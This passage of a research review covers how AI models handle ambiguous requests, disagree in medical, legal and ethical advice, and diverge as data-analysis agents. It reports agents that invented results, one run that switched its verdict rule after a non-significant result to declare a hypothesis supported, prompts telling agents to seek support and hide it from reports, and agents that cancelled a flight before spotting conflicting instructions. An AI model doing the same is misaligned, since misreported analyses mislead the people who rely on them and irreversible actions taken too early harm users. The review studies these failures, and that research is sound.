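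If a system using this rule overlooks a possibility, it may choose an action that isn't shared by all of them. It may also never act if it considers too many, because each extra possibility can only remove actions from the intersection. For example, it could always add the possibility that some resident secretly hates apartment 1. Using the rule outside a benchmark therefore takes judgment about which possibilities are reasonable.

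### Acting when a question is needed

Other studies have found the opposite problem. *AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that had no definite answer as written. In one question, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give. A 10-kilogram dog would get 50 milligrams and a 30-kilogram dog 150, so the model should ask for the dog's weight or explain that the dose depends on it.

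The models often gave a definite answer when they should have held back, and larger models were hardly any better. Fine-tuning for reasoning made models 24% less likely on average to hold back when they should. The fine-tuned models often invented the missing details, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, but in 2026 Nguyen-Hien and colleagues similarly found that ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

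A model may recognise that a question is ambiguous and still answer it without asking for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA. Most of the models identified 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether each one was ambiguous, but when given only the question, they nearly always answered it. Even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions, and adding relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less.

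Newer models have the same problem when they carry out tasks. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks for agents that use tools. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other, which has a missing detail, a conflict or some other problem. Across 17 models, the average success rate was 80.6% on the tasks they should have completed and 59.1% on the others. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in only 59.5% of pairs.

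In one task, the agent had to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Several models cancelled the flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, so the traveller already had no flight by the time a model could ask for clarification.

### How both findings can be true

Gemini 3.1 Pro showed opposite error patterns on the two benchmarks. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, it asked a question or proposed a change on 11.3% of the tasks where it should have acted, and did neither on 5.5% of the tasks that called for one. In AgentAbstain, it failed 9.5% of the tasks it should have completed and 34.6% of the tasks where it should have held back. The two benchmarks count errors differently, but the contrast suggests that a model doesn't have one fixed tendency to ask too much or too little.

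The prompts probably explain much of the difference. Li and colleagues' prompts mention the gap and offer asking as an option, so a model can err by treating any gap as a reason to ask. An ordinary request doesn't mention the gap, and the model may wrongly fill it with a guess. Su and Cardie's results fit this explanation. Most of the models called clear questions ambiguous too often when the prompt raised the issue of ambiguity, but the same models answered almost everything when it didn't.

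Timing may also matter. Li and colleagues' prompts contain all the facts from the start, whereas in 37% of AgentAbstain's pairs the problem appears only once the agent is using its tools. In 74% of the failures of this kind, the agent carried on even though a tool had already returned the information that should have stopped it.

Making a model more willing to ask would lead it to miss fewer necessary questions but ask more unnecessary ones. To avoid both errors, it has to identify the facts that would change its action, and current models are poor at this. Tang and colleagues' benchmark, Ask2Decide, pairs facts that change the best plan with similar facts that don't. In a ride-planning task, for example, the best plan changes if one vehicle has to be back by 10:00 instead of 11:40, but not if another has to be back by 10:40.

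Three of the four tested models asked questions regularly. Before submitting a plan, these models learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the similar facts that didn't. On one set of large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions and still learned only 37% of the facts that mattered. Across all 43 tasks, its first plan was impossible to carry out 58% of the time. It planned well when the prompt included the missing facts. On a scale where 0 is the best possible plan and 1 is an impossible one, its first plans averaged 0.03 with those facts in the prompt and 0.60 when it had to ask for them.

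One remedy is to split the decision into steps. *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (Sun, 2026) tested this on calendar requests, which need a date, start time, duration and list of attendees. When a small IBM model decided on its own whether to ask for missing details, it completed only 10% of the requests that lacked all four. It completed all of them when it first checked for missing details and a fixed rule then required a question if any were missing.

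Separate steps also make errors easier to find. On some requests that lacked only the duration, the system using Llama 3 8B, another small model, correctly identified the gap and decided to ask, but then asked for the start time, which the user had already given. Restricting questions to the missing details raised the success rate on requests with one gap from 75% to 100%. Calendar events are an easy case, though, because they always need the same four details. For most requests, a system would first have to work out which details could change its action.

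## Conflicting recommendations in medicine and law

Doctors who read the same notes can recommend different treatments, and judges who hear the same arguments can side with different parties. So conflicting advice from a model in these fields doesn't prove that it made a mistake. If competent people would defend both recommendations, the disagreement is probably reasonable. If a recommendation rests on a false statement, or changes when nothing relevant has changed, something has gone wrong. Many studies only count how often the answers differ, without checking which of these is the case.

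### Four decisions on a hospital ward

For *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) wrote four short cases about decisions where guidelines give limited direction and doctors' practice varies. In March and April 2025, they put each case to each of six models five times, using a new conversation each time. Five of the models were general-purpose (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash), and the sixth, OpenEvidence, specialises in medicine.

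In one case, a 58-year-old man is in hospital with heart failure, coronary artery disease and kidney disease. His haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, has been low throughout his stay, at 7 to 7.5 grams per decilitre, and falls to 6.9 on the sixth day. Models disagreed on whether he should have a blood transfusion that day. Those that recommended one relied on a common threshold of 7. Those that recommended waiting emphasised that he was stable and that the extra fluid could overload his heart.

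The table counts each model by the recommendation it gave most often:

| Decision | Split between models | Reasons for acting | Reasons against | Lowest within-model agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuse the man with heart failure | 4 for, 2 against (67/33) | His haemoglobin is below 7. | He is stable, and fluid could overload his heart. | 0.6 |
| Restart a blood thinner after treatment for a bleeding ulcer | 3 for, 3 against (50/50) | Doctors have stopped the bleeding. | The ulcer needs time to heal. | 0.6 |
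| Send home a man recovering from pneumonia whose kidney test is slightly worse | 3 for, 3 against (50/50) | The change is small, and staying in hospital has risks. | It could be the start of a kidney injury. | 0.8 |
| Give a short-acting blood thinner while a woman stops her usual one for a procedure | 1 for, 5 against (17/83) | Her risk of clots is unusually high. | Guidelines generally advise against it. | 0.6 |

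The lowest possible within-model agreement is 0.6, because with two options and five runs, one option must come up at least three times. Of the 24 combinations of model and case, 12 were unanimous, six split 4–1 and six split 3–2. Five runs are too few to conclude much more. Landon and colleagues also counted "I would lean toward" the same as "I would definitely", so some of the changes may have been between two weak preferences.

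The disagreements about the transfusion and the ulcer look reasonable, since the responses on both sides cited real risks. But the researchers didn't give the cases to any doctors. In a blog post for Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, they wrote that six clinicians would likely disagree too, and that conflicting answers from the same model surprised them more.

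In the kidney case, Gemini clearly misapplied the usual definition of acute kidney injury. The definition requires creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work less well, to rise by at least 0.3 milligrams per decilitre within 48 hours, or to 1.5 times its normal level within a week. The patient's creatinine had risen by 0.25 milligrams per decilitre in a day. Gemini recommended keeping the patient in hospital all five times. Two other models usually recommended the same thing because the rise might be an early sign of injury, which is a fair concern. Gemini's recommendation was therefore defensible despite its faulty reasoning. Rerunning the case wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because Gemini repeated it each time.

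None of the models' responses explicitly mentioned that the decisions were uncertain. A doctor who asked only once would have had no warning that another run or another model might recommend the opposite.

### Cancer boards

Those six models are now old, but newer ones also change their recommendations. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026) used 107 real cases of liver, pancreas and biliary cancer from a South Korean hospital. A board of surgeons, oncologists and other specialists had already chosen a treatment for each patient. The researchers gave four models a summary of each case, without the board's decision, and asked them four times, in separate conversations, to choose between surgery, chemotherapy, radiotherapy, monitoring and further tests.

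| Model | Repeats that differed from the first answer | Pairs of answers that agreed | First answer matched the board | Most common answer matched the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 87.1% | 67.3% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 74.5% | 68.2% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.0% | 74.0% | 48.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 30.2% | 67.8% | 72.9% | 69.3% |

The last column leaves out the five to ten cases per model in which two answers tied for most common. GPT-4o looks closest to the board if you take each model's first answer, but Gemini looks closest if you take the most common one. Claude did much worse in the third column than in the fourth because its first answers happened to be unusual for it.

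Agreement with the board is also weak evidence of a model's skill, because the board chose chemotherapy for 77 of the 107 patients. A program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have matched the board 72% of the time, about as often as the best models did. All four models were worse at identifying the patients whom the board sent for surgery.

Jo and colleagues stress that the board's decision isn't necessarily the only correct one. In 17 cases, all four models' first answers differed from it. The odds of this were about ten times higher when the board had recorded low agreement among its members, as you would expect if these were close calls. But the board recorded low agreement in only seven cases, and the plausible range for the increase in odds runs from 1.5 to 69 times. The scoring also exaggerated some differences. If the board wanted chemotherapy followed by surgery and a model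 recommended operating straight away, the researchers counted a disagreement, although both plans included an operation.

The study can't establish whether a model's conflicting answers were both acceptable, because nobody asked the board about the treatments it hadn't chosen. It also can't show how much experts disagree with each other, because it included only one board.

An earlier trial does show this for soft tissue sarcoma, a rare type of cancer. Specialist boards at 21 centres in Germany and Austria each recommended treatment for the same five patients. Li, Kalisa and colleagues (2025), in *The imitation game*, then gave the cases to four models 21 times each. These are the shares of centres, or of runs, that gave the most common recommendation:

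| Case | 21 centres | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3% | 100% | 100% | 47.6% | 38.1% |
| 2 | 61.9% | 100% | 61.9% | 28.6% | 42.9% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 42.9% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 52.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 9.5% | 100% | 100% | 90.5% | 47.6% |

In case 5, no more than two centres supported any one treatment plan, yet Claude gave the same plan in all 21 runs and Llama gave a different plan in all 21 of its runs. Rerunning either model would have made its answer look certain, even though specialists had almost no consensus.

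The researchers set the temperature to zero for every model except o1, which made those models more likely to repeat their answers. In any case, running one model 21 times is more like asking one centre 21 times than asking 21 centres. The centres also disagreed partly about the order of treatments. When Li and colleagues ignored whether radiotherapy and chemotherapy came before or after surgery, and left out heat treatment, agreement among the centres rose from 14.3% to 47.6% in case 1 and from 9.5% to 33.3% in case 5.

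In case 1, Claude recommended radiotherapy followed by surgery, which none of the 21 centres had suggested. That counts against the recommendation, but the centres were so divided that a 22nd might have chosen it. The models also saw only a few images from each patient's scans, whereas the centres had the full set.

Some of the models' second choices were plainly wrong, including two that were among the most consistent answers in the study. For the patient in case 5, who had a tumour behind the knee, DeepSeek named amputation as the best alternative in 18 of 21 runs, although German guidelines say doctors should first explore every option that saves the limb. In case 4, three of the models nearly always offered monitoring as the alternative for a patient with worsening digestive problems, an answer Li and colleagues call clearly inaccurate.

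### Legal questions that split the judges

Appeal courts are a good source of open questions because dissenting judges publish their reasons. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) uses 500 US federal appeals in which one judge dissented. The researchers used o1 to condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side, with the names changed so that models would be less likely to recognise the case. They then asked three models which side should win, 20 times per question, at temperature zero.

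A model counted as *unstable* on a question if its 20 answers weren't all the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, which doesn't allow a temperature of zero, was tested on 50 questions and was unstable on 14 of them, or 28%. This measure treats a single differing answer the same as a 10–10 split, and many of the unstable results for GPT-4o and Gemini were close to unanimous.

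A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions on the same question. The legal analysis was sound in all of them, and the conclusions differed only because the answers gave the arguments different weight. One question was about a restriction on commercial speech. Such a restriction is lawful only if it goes no further than necessary, and all three models sometimes found that it met this test and sometimes that it didn't.

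This is better evidence of reasonable disagreement than the medical studies provide, because real judges had split over the cases and the expert accepted the reasoning on both sides. (If Dworkin is right that hard cases nearly always have a right answer, one answer in each pair was still wrong, but it wasn't careless.)

Only 24 of the 500 questions made all three models unstable, compared with the 11 or 12 expected by chance. If the closeness of a case made models unstable, you would expect more questions to affect all three, so closeness may not be the cause. Perhaps all 500 questions were close enough to go either way, and quirks of each model determined which ones did.

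Asking several models wouldn't have helped much in predicting the court's decision. Any two models agreed with each other 70% to 79% of the time, but each agreed with the court only 46% to 54% of the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the summaries may have favoured one side, or that the models had similar training.

Newer models still give different answers to such questions, depending on who wrote the arguments. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used 15 split decisions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, with the American ones drawn from the same collection. Four models wrote arguments for both sides. Another 20 set-ups, including versions of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, acted as judges and chose between arguments by different writers. The researchers assigned the writers to sides at random, so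 each should have won about half the time if only the merits mattered, but the stronger writers typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest writer faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90%.

Some of that is how courts are supposed to work, since a better advocate may raise a point the other side missed. But two people with identical cases could get different results because they used different models to prepare them. It's hard to say how much influence is too much when there is no agreed right answer. A low score isn't always good either, because a judge that chose at random would appear impossible to persuade.

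### When the law is clearer

Models vary less when a legal question has a settled answer. An article in the *National Law Review* (December 2025) describes tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, with 1,000 runs per task. The models were 97% to 100% consistent on multiple-choice questions about legal knowledge, but only 17% to 61% consistent on complex legal analysis, where both the conclusion and the reasoning had to match. Part of the gap comes from the format, because a multiple-choice answer has no reasoning to compare.

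Models are sometimes much more uniform than judges. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated with language models an experiment in which 61 US federal judges had decided which state's law applied to a car accident. Kansas limits damages for pain and suffering to $250,000, and Nebraska has no limit. Some judges had to apply a firm rule, which selects the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had to apply a looser standard, which selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Earlier decisions take that to be the state where both parties live. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the expected result every time, while the judges reached it 52% of the time.

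Departing from the firm rule was probably a mistake, but judges who departed from the looser standard may have been using the discretion it allows, so the 52% can't be read as a simple error rate.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o followed precedent in a war crimes appeal and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was. The 31 federal judges who had decided the same appeal gave less weight to precedent and favoured the sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran point out that some legal scholars think judges are right to depart from formal law when it leads to injustice, a view that makes the model's consistency a weakness.

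### Disagreements about values

Some of the largest differences in advice are between models, even when each model gives much the same advice every time. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment about breaking contracts. Suppose a company has agreed to do a job, then gets a better offer. It could break the contract, compensate the first customer in full and still come out ahead. Some legal scholars think this is fine, because a contract is in effect a choice between performing and paying. Others think it wrongs the customer even if the customer loses no money.

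GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9%. All the models correctly calculated the price at which breaking it would be profitable, so arithmetic errors don't explain the difference. Rizner, who works for a company that sells legal software, concludes that choosing a model means choosing a philosophy of contract.

This is a clear case of reasonable disagreement, since the scholars on each side know the facts and the law and still differ. The effect of telling the models to act as the client's lawyer is harder to defend. This instruction raised Claude Opus 4.1's likelihood of recommending a breach by 24.4 percentage points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21.0 points. A lawyer's duties could justify a change in the advice, but it's not obvious why they would justify opposite changes.

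Medical ethics also involves conflicts between values. In October 2026, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, published an audit of five models on 60 invented dilemmas. Each model had to say yes or no to a proposed action, three times per dilemma, at temperature zero. The models gave the same answer all three times in 85% to 100% of cases. Two different models agreed 79% of the time on average, and at least one model dissented in 27 of the 59 cases that all five answered. (Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer the other one.)

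Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, accounts for much of this disagreement. It was the only model to differ from the others in 13 of the 27 cases, and in 12 of those it answered no when the others answered yes. The other four models disagreed with one another in just 14 cases. Overall, only 17% of Llama 3 8B's answers were yes, compared with 39% to 44% for the others, so it may simply have tended to answer no.

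The audit can't distinguish reasonable disagreement from error. Mitsuyama and colleagues rated the difficulty of each dilemma but didn't define correct answers, and no clinical ethicist reviewed the responses. The models split on nine of the 17 easy dilemmas and four of the eight hard ones. If they split only where reasonable people could disagree, you might expect them to split less often on the easy dilemmas, but these numbers are small. The descriptions were also typically only 18 words long, so the models may have filled in different details.

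Agreement between models can be misleading too. In two of seven sampled cases where every model answered no, their main reasons differed materially, so adding one more fact might lead them to different answers.

### Changes that no fact justifies

Researchers can show that advice is faulty without knowing the right answer if the advice changes when they alter something that shouldn't matter. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested how models interpret legal language by asking slightly different versions of the same question. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of 15 models and 138 scenarios, the model gave both possible judgments at least once. This doesn't mean the models were usually evenly divided, but minor changes in phrasing shouldn't decide what a legal term covers.

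Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested whether models give different advice when told the chance of failure instead of the chance of success. The two figures are equivalent, since a treatment with a 60% chance of success has a 40% chance of failure. The researchers wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights, and described each with four different probabilities. They then asked seven models whether to go ahead, and the models could answer yes, no or uncertain.

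The answer changed in 32.4% of comparisons. It went directly from "yes" to "no", or the reverse, in only 0.63%. Mentioning failure usually made the advice more cautious. In about 60% of the changes, "uncertain" became "no", and in another 32%, "yes" became "uncertain". Some of these changes might not affect what the user does, since someone told either "uncertain" or "no" may decide not to go ahead. But a user who would have gone ahead after a "yes" could well hold back after an "uncertain".

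Ordinary variation between runs doesn't explain the result. In a smaller test with three models and more conversational wording, answers to the two descriptions differed 34.3% of the time, compared with 7.1% for repeated answers to the same description. Testing these models only by rerunning identical prompts would have missed most of the inconsistency.

The scenarios mostly leave out how much risk the user is willing to take, so yes and no could both be reasonable answers to many of them. But the answer shouldn't depend on which of two equivalent figures the user mentions. People who mention failure may be more worried about it and better suited to cautious advice, but the system would be guessing at their preferences when it could ask about them directly.

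Telling the models to work out both probabilities and base their advice on them reduced the changes from 34.2% to 22.8%. Putting both probabilities in the prompt reduced them to 6.7%, about the same as the variation between identical runs. An application could automatically add the missing probability whenever a user gives only one.

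## Conflicting conclusions from the same data

Data analysts can reach opposite conclusions when testing the same hypothesis on the same data. Suppose they want to know whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. They have records of the cards each referee gave each player, and ratings of the players' skin tone. They still have to decide what to do about players nobody rated, whether to treat skin tone as a scale or divide it into light and dark, and what kind of statistical model to use. They also have to choose *controls*, other factors the analysis adjusts for, such as a player's position. Often several options are defensible, so the request is as open as the scholarship question.

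In 2018, 29 research teams used the same data to test whether referees are more likely to give red cards to darker-skinned players than to lighter-skinned ones. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence of bias and nine didn't (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*). The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026, *ForkSCOPE*), so one team found slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players and another found nearly triple the odds.

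A later study had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as unemployment benefits. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, and the organisers could explain less than 5% of the variation.

### Replacing the teams with AI agents

Studies like these take months or years to coordinate. Bertran and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents and collected 4,946 analyses. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, so that agents wouldn't disagree merely because they were measuring different things. The agent then cleaned the data, chose the variables and statistical model, ran its own code, and stated whether the results supported the hypothesis.

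The three datasets were the football data, data from a randomised trial of whether AI assistance changes how long programmers take, and surveys of American voters, which the agents used to study TV news and political views. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models.

A separate auditor, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full record of each run. It rejected runs that invented results, estimated the wrong quantity or left out the uncertainty, and 3,303 runs (67%) passed. Rejecting unsound analyses reduced the disagreement, but the remaining estimates for the voter surveys still ranged from negative to positive. The auditor wasn't perfect, and it used the same language model as some of the analysts. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a reasonable analysis depends on the standards the auditor applies.

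The researchers also gave the agents different personas:

| Persona | What the prompt told the agent | Runs that failed the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | The hypothesis is probably false. | 21% |
| Standard | Nothing about the hypothesis | 23% |
| Positive | The hypothesis is true. | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search for the strongest defensible evidence in favour. | 53% |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | Do the same by any means, and don't mention it in the report. | 57% |

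From the first persona to the last, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis rose by 34 percentage points for the voter surveys and 66 points for the programming trial. The audit removed many of the most aggressive analyses, which narrowed the differences between personas but did not eliminate them. The difference between the negative and positive personas was modest, so telling an agent to search for support mattered much more than telling it what to expect. Different language models given the same persona also often supported the football and programming hypotheses at quite different rates.

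Agents can disagree even without personas. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six language models to analyse government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, for a total of 480 attempts. The instructions didn't specify how to sort the records, how to handle missing values or exactly which records to include. The estimates fell into distinct clusters, some positive and some negative, and varied even at temperature zero. Most runs found no significant relationship, but a few could have led a reader to conclude that one existed.

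In November, *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) tested whether newer agents converge on the best analysis. It gave 150 Claude Code agents six hypotheses about financial markets, in a design modelled on an earlier study of 164 human teams. The agents didn't converge, and having them review each other's work didn't remove the spread. Agents' results can also be distributed differently from people's, as they were when Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) had AI models repeat the human study for *AI "Errors"*.

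### When an assigned belief changes the answer

Two studies from the summer of 2026 gave agents a political belief and the survey data from the immigration study, and got different results.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (July 2026), Miao, Pritchard and Zou assigned some agents the view that immigration laws should be much tougher and others the view that they should be much looser. They told both groups to analyse the data rigorously and did not ask either to reach a particular result. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses, with the earlier results in view, then chose one of the 100 analyses as its main finding.

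For each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population, the two groups' estimates of the change in support for welfare differed by 2.0 percentage points on average. The difference was 2.8 points among human teams with opposing views. The agents also diverged on three questions about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. The two groups still differed by 0.8 points, so the beliefs could produce a disagreement even when the data contained no real effect.

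Few of the analyses had obvious faults. An AI reviewer using a different language model passed 137 of the 160 main findings across the four questions. In a sample of 40, at least two of three human reviewers accepted 31. But the human reviewers agreed only weakly (0.30 on a measure interpreted like Fleiss' kappa), so the soundness of a given analysis was partly a matter of opinion.

A month earlier, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* that an assigned belief changed agents' methods but not their overall results. They ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each with no assigned belief, and 20 times each with a prompt assigning the belief that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. With the belief, Claude Code tended to include more countries and Codex tended to add more adjustments, but the average estimate barely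 changed for either agent, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, which could easily be chance.

The two studies differed in several ways:

| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two opposite beliefs | One belief against none |
| When the agent chose its methods | Over ten rounds, after seeing earlier results | In a written plan, before running anything |
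| Estimate that counted | One that the agent selected | The average of all those it produced |
| Measures of support for welfare | Any of six, or a combination | All six, separately or combined |
| Language models | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a check on GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 |

The most important difference is probably whether agents could see results while choosing their methods. In Miao and colleagues' first round, before the agents had any results, the two groups' estimates were nearly identical. The gap grew from round to round, and again when the agents picked their main finding. An agent told to plan everything in advance is in much the same position as an agent in the first round.

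The way each study summarised its estimates can't fully explain the gaps, because in Miao and colleagues' study even the averages of all the tenth-round analyses differed. The choice of measures probably can't either, because similar gaps appeared when the researchers fixed the measures of immigration and welfare support in advance.

Comparing opposite beliefs should also produce a larger gap than comparing one belief with none. But no experiment has changed these features one at a time, and 20 runs per group are too few to rule out a moderate effect on verdicts.

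### From one choice to a changed verdict

The agents' notes show how a disagreement can begin. Two of Miao and colleagues' agents, one from the anti-immigration group and one from the pro-immigration group, ran nearly the same simple analysis and found that countries with more immigrants had slightly less support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent took this as evidence that immigration reduces support. The pro-immigration agent objected that countries differ in many other ways and decided to add *fixed effects*, which in effect compare each country only with itself at other times.

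Some invented figures show why this choice can matter:

| Country and year | Immigrant share | Support for welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A, 2006 | 5% | 80% |
| A, 2016 | 7% | 82% |
| B, 2006 | 15% | 60% |
| B, 2016 | 17% | 62% |

In a straight line fitted to all four points, support falls by about 1.9 points for each extra point of immigration. With fixed effects for countries, it rises by 1 point instead, because support rose at that rate within both countries. The first analysis supports the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for welfare, and the second contradicts it.

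In the real data, country fixed effects made a positive estimate somewhat less likely, so the pro-immigration agent's objection didn't reliably help its side. The measure of immigration mattered more. Analyses that used the stock of immigrants (the share of residents born abroad) tended strongly to produce negative estimates, while those that used the flow (the number of recent arrivals) tended to produce positive ones. Agents with the pro-immigration belief used flows more often.

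An agent can also change its verdict without changing its estimates much. Alizadeh and colleagues explicitly told a third set of agents to try defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code then supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from two. But the share of its estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, which could be chance. Codex hardly changed, supporting the hypothesis in five runs instead of three.

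In one of the Claude Code runs, the agent's main test used a combined index of the welfare questions, and the effect on that index wasn't statistically significant. By its own plan, the agent should have concluded that the data didn't support the hypothesis. Instead, it noted that the conclusion depended on how it summarised the results, switched to a looser rule based on counting individual results, and declared the hypothesis supported.

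Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's shift mainly to plans with no rule for reaching a verdict, which made up 12 of the 20. But 18 runs ended in support, including at least six of the eight with a rule, so writing down a rule evidently wasn't enough to prevent the shift.

### What a whole set of analyses reveals

A reader of only one of these analyses can't tell how many others the analyst tried. Without special instructions, Claude Code supported the immigration hypothesis in 10% of runs. At that rate, someone who ran it 20 times would have an 88% chance of getting at least one supportive report to publish. Miao and colleagues' agents took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68 per run, so this kind of selective reporting is now cheap.

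One defence is to publish the whole set of analyses. A *specification curve* orders their estimates from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one. Miao and colleagues made one from 4,392 immigration analyses that had passed review, including some by agents with no assigned belief. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range about 2.8 times as wide as a typical analysis's 95% confidence interval, so for this question the choice of method created more uncertainty than the random sampling of people did.

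They also propose an *m-value*, which measures how unusual a result is within the set. If $t$ is the reported result and $T$ is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the set, then

$$m=2\min\{P(T\le t),\,P(T\ge t)\}$$

One human team's strongly negative result had an m-value of 0.03, meaning that only about 1.5% of the agents' analyses were at least as negative. Of all the human results compared with the agents', 13.5% had m-values below 0.05, whereas 5% would if they were drawn at random from the agents' results.

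Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with selective reporting by the human researchers. Alternatively, people may use methods that agents don't. Using different agents, Alizadeh and colleagues compared about 857,000 pairs of analyses across humans, Claude Code and Codex, and found that no agent's analysis matched a human one on all 174 recorded choices. A small m-value shows that a result is unusual for that set. The analyst may have picked it for its conclusion, or the agents may have overlooked a good method.

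Nor does counting the analyses show which conclusion is true. In Miao and colleagues' set, 71% of the estimates were negative, but that doesn't mean there is a 71% chance that immigration reduces support for welfare. Suppose 20% of analyses using stocks give a positive estimate and 80% of those using flows do. With 100 of each, half of the estimates are positive. With 300 using stocks and 100 using flows, only 35% are. Nothing about immigration has changed, only how often the agents chose each measure. (The two measures may even answer different questions, since living among many immigrants isn't the same as seeing many arrive.)

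The analyses also aren't independent evidence, because they all use the same data. If the survey misses people who distrust the government, for example, thousands of analyses could share the resulting error. Some analyses may also be near-copies of others. Alizadeh and colleagues found clusters of up to 18 identical analyses, mostly because agents kept rechecking the same method.

A set of analyses is more useful for finding which choices need better justification. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the method that one human team in the football study had documented, and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the details the team hadn't written down made little difference to its result.

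### Choices that fixed lists miss

Researchers who map a set of analyses usually start with a list of choices to look for. Miao and colleagues told their agents to vary seven things, including the measures, the controls and the statistical method. Bertran and colleagues sorted their agents' choices into a fixed list afterwards, but 33% of the 1,120 choices they extracted from 207 of the football analyses didn't fit it.

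ForkSCOPE, a system that Balaji and colleagues published in September 2026, builds the list from the analyses themselves. A language model reads each program and its report, extracts every decision, and groups decisions that do the same thing. It then identifies forks, which are sets of alternatives that a competent analyst couldn't combine in the same program. Dropping the unrated players and estimating their skin tone belong to the same fork, for example, but using two different controls counts as two separate choices because an analyst could include both.

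ForkSCOPE found 317 forks in 204 of the agents' football analyses and 19 by human teams. Most were rare, but 17 were both common and contested. About 60% of the most frequent decision points had no counterpart in Bertran and colleagues' list. Some of these were easy to overlook, such as whether to turn off all the software's warnings.

The analytical choice most closely associated with the agents' verdicts was how to calculate standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an estimate. This choice can change a verdict without changing the estimate. An estimate of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.04 is 2.5 standard errors from zero, which is significant by the usual threshold of about 2. If another defensible method gives a standard error of 0.06, the same estimate is only 1.7 standard errors away and isn't significant.

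This association doesn't prove that the standard errors caused the verdicts, because the agents made their choices in combination and none was randomly assigned. Repeated runs on identical input produced between about 281 and 317 forks, so the exact number isn't reliable. The common forks were much more stable. All 40 that appeared in more than ten analyses came out the same in two builds from scratch.

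The written reports also left out some of the choices made in the code. ForkSCOPE could recover only about 64% of the decisions in the agents' programs from the reports alone, and about 53% of those in the human teams' programs.

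## Choosing which reasonable response to give

Suppose the scholarship committee has discussed whether to reward merit or need and can't agree. Asking which matters more won't help, and no action is acceptable under both standards, because there is one scholarship and two students. The committee asks a model whether the money should go to student A, who has the higher grades, or student B, who has the greater need. The system has four options:

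| Policy | What the committee gets | What happens if many committees ask | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
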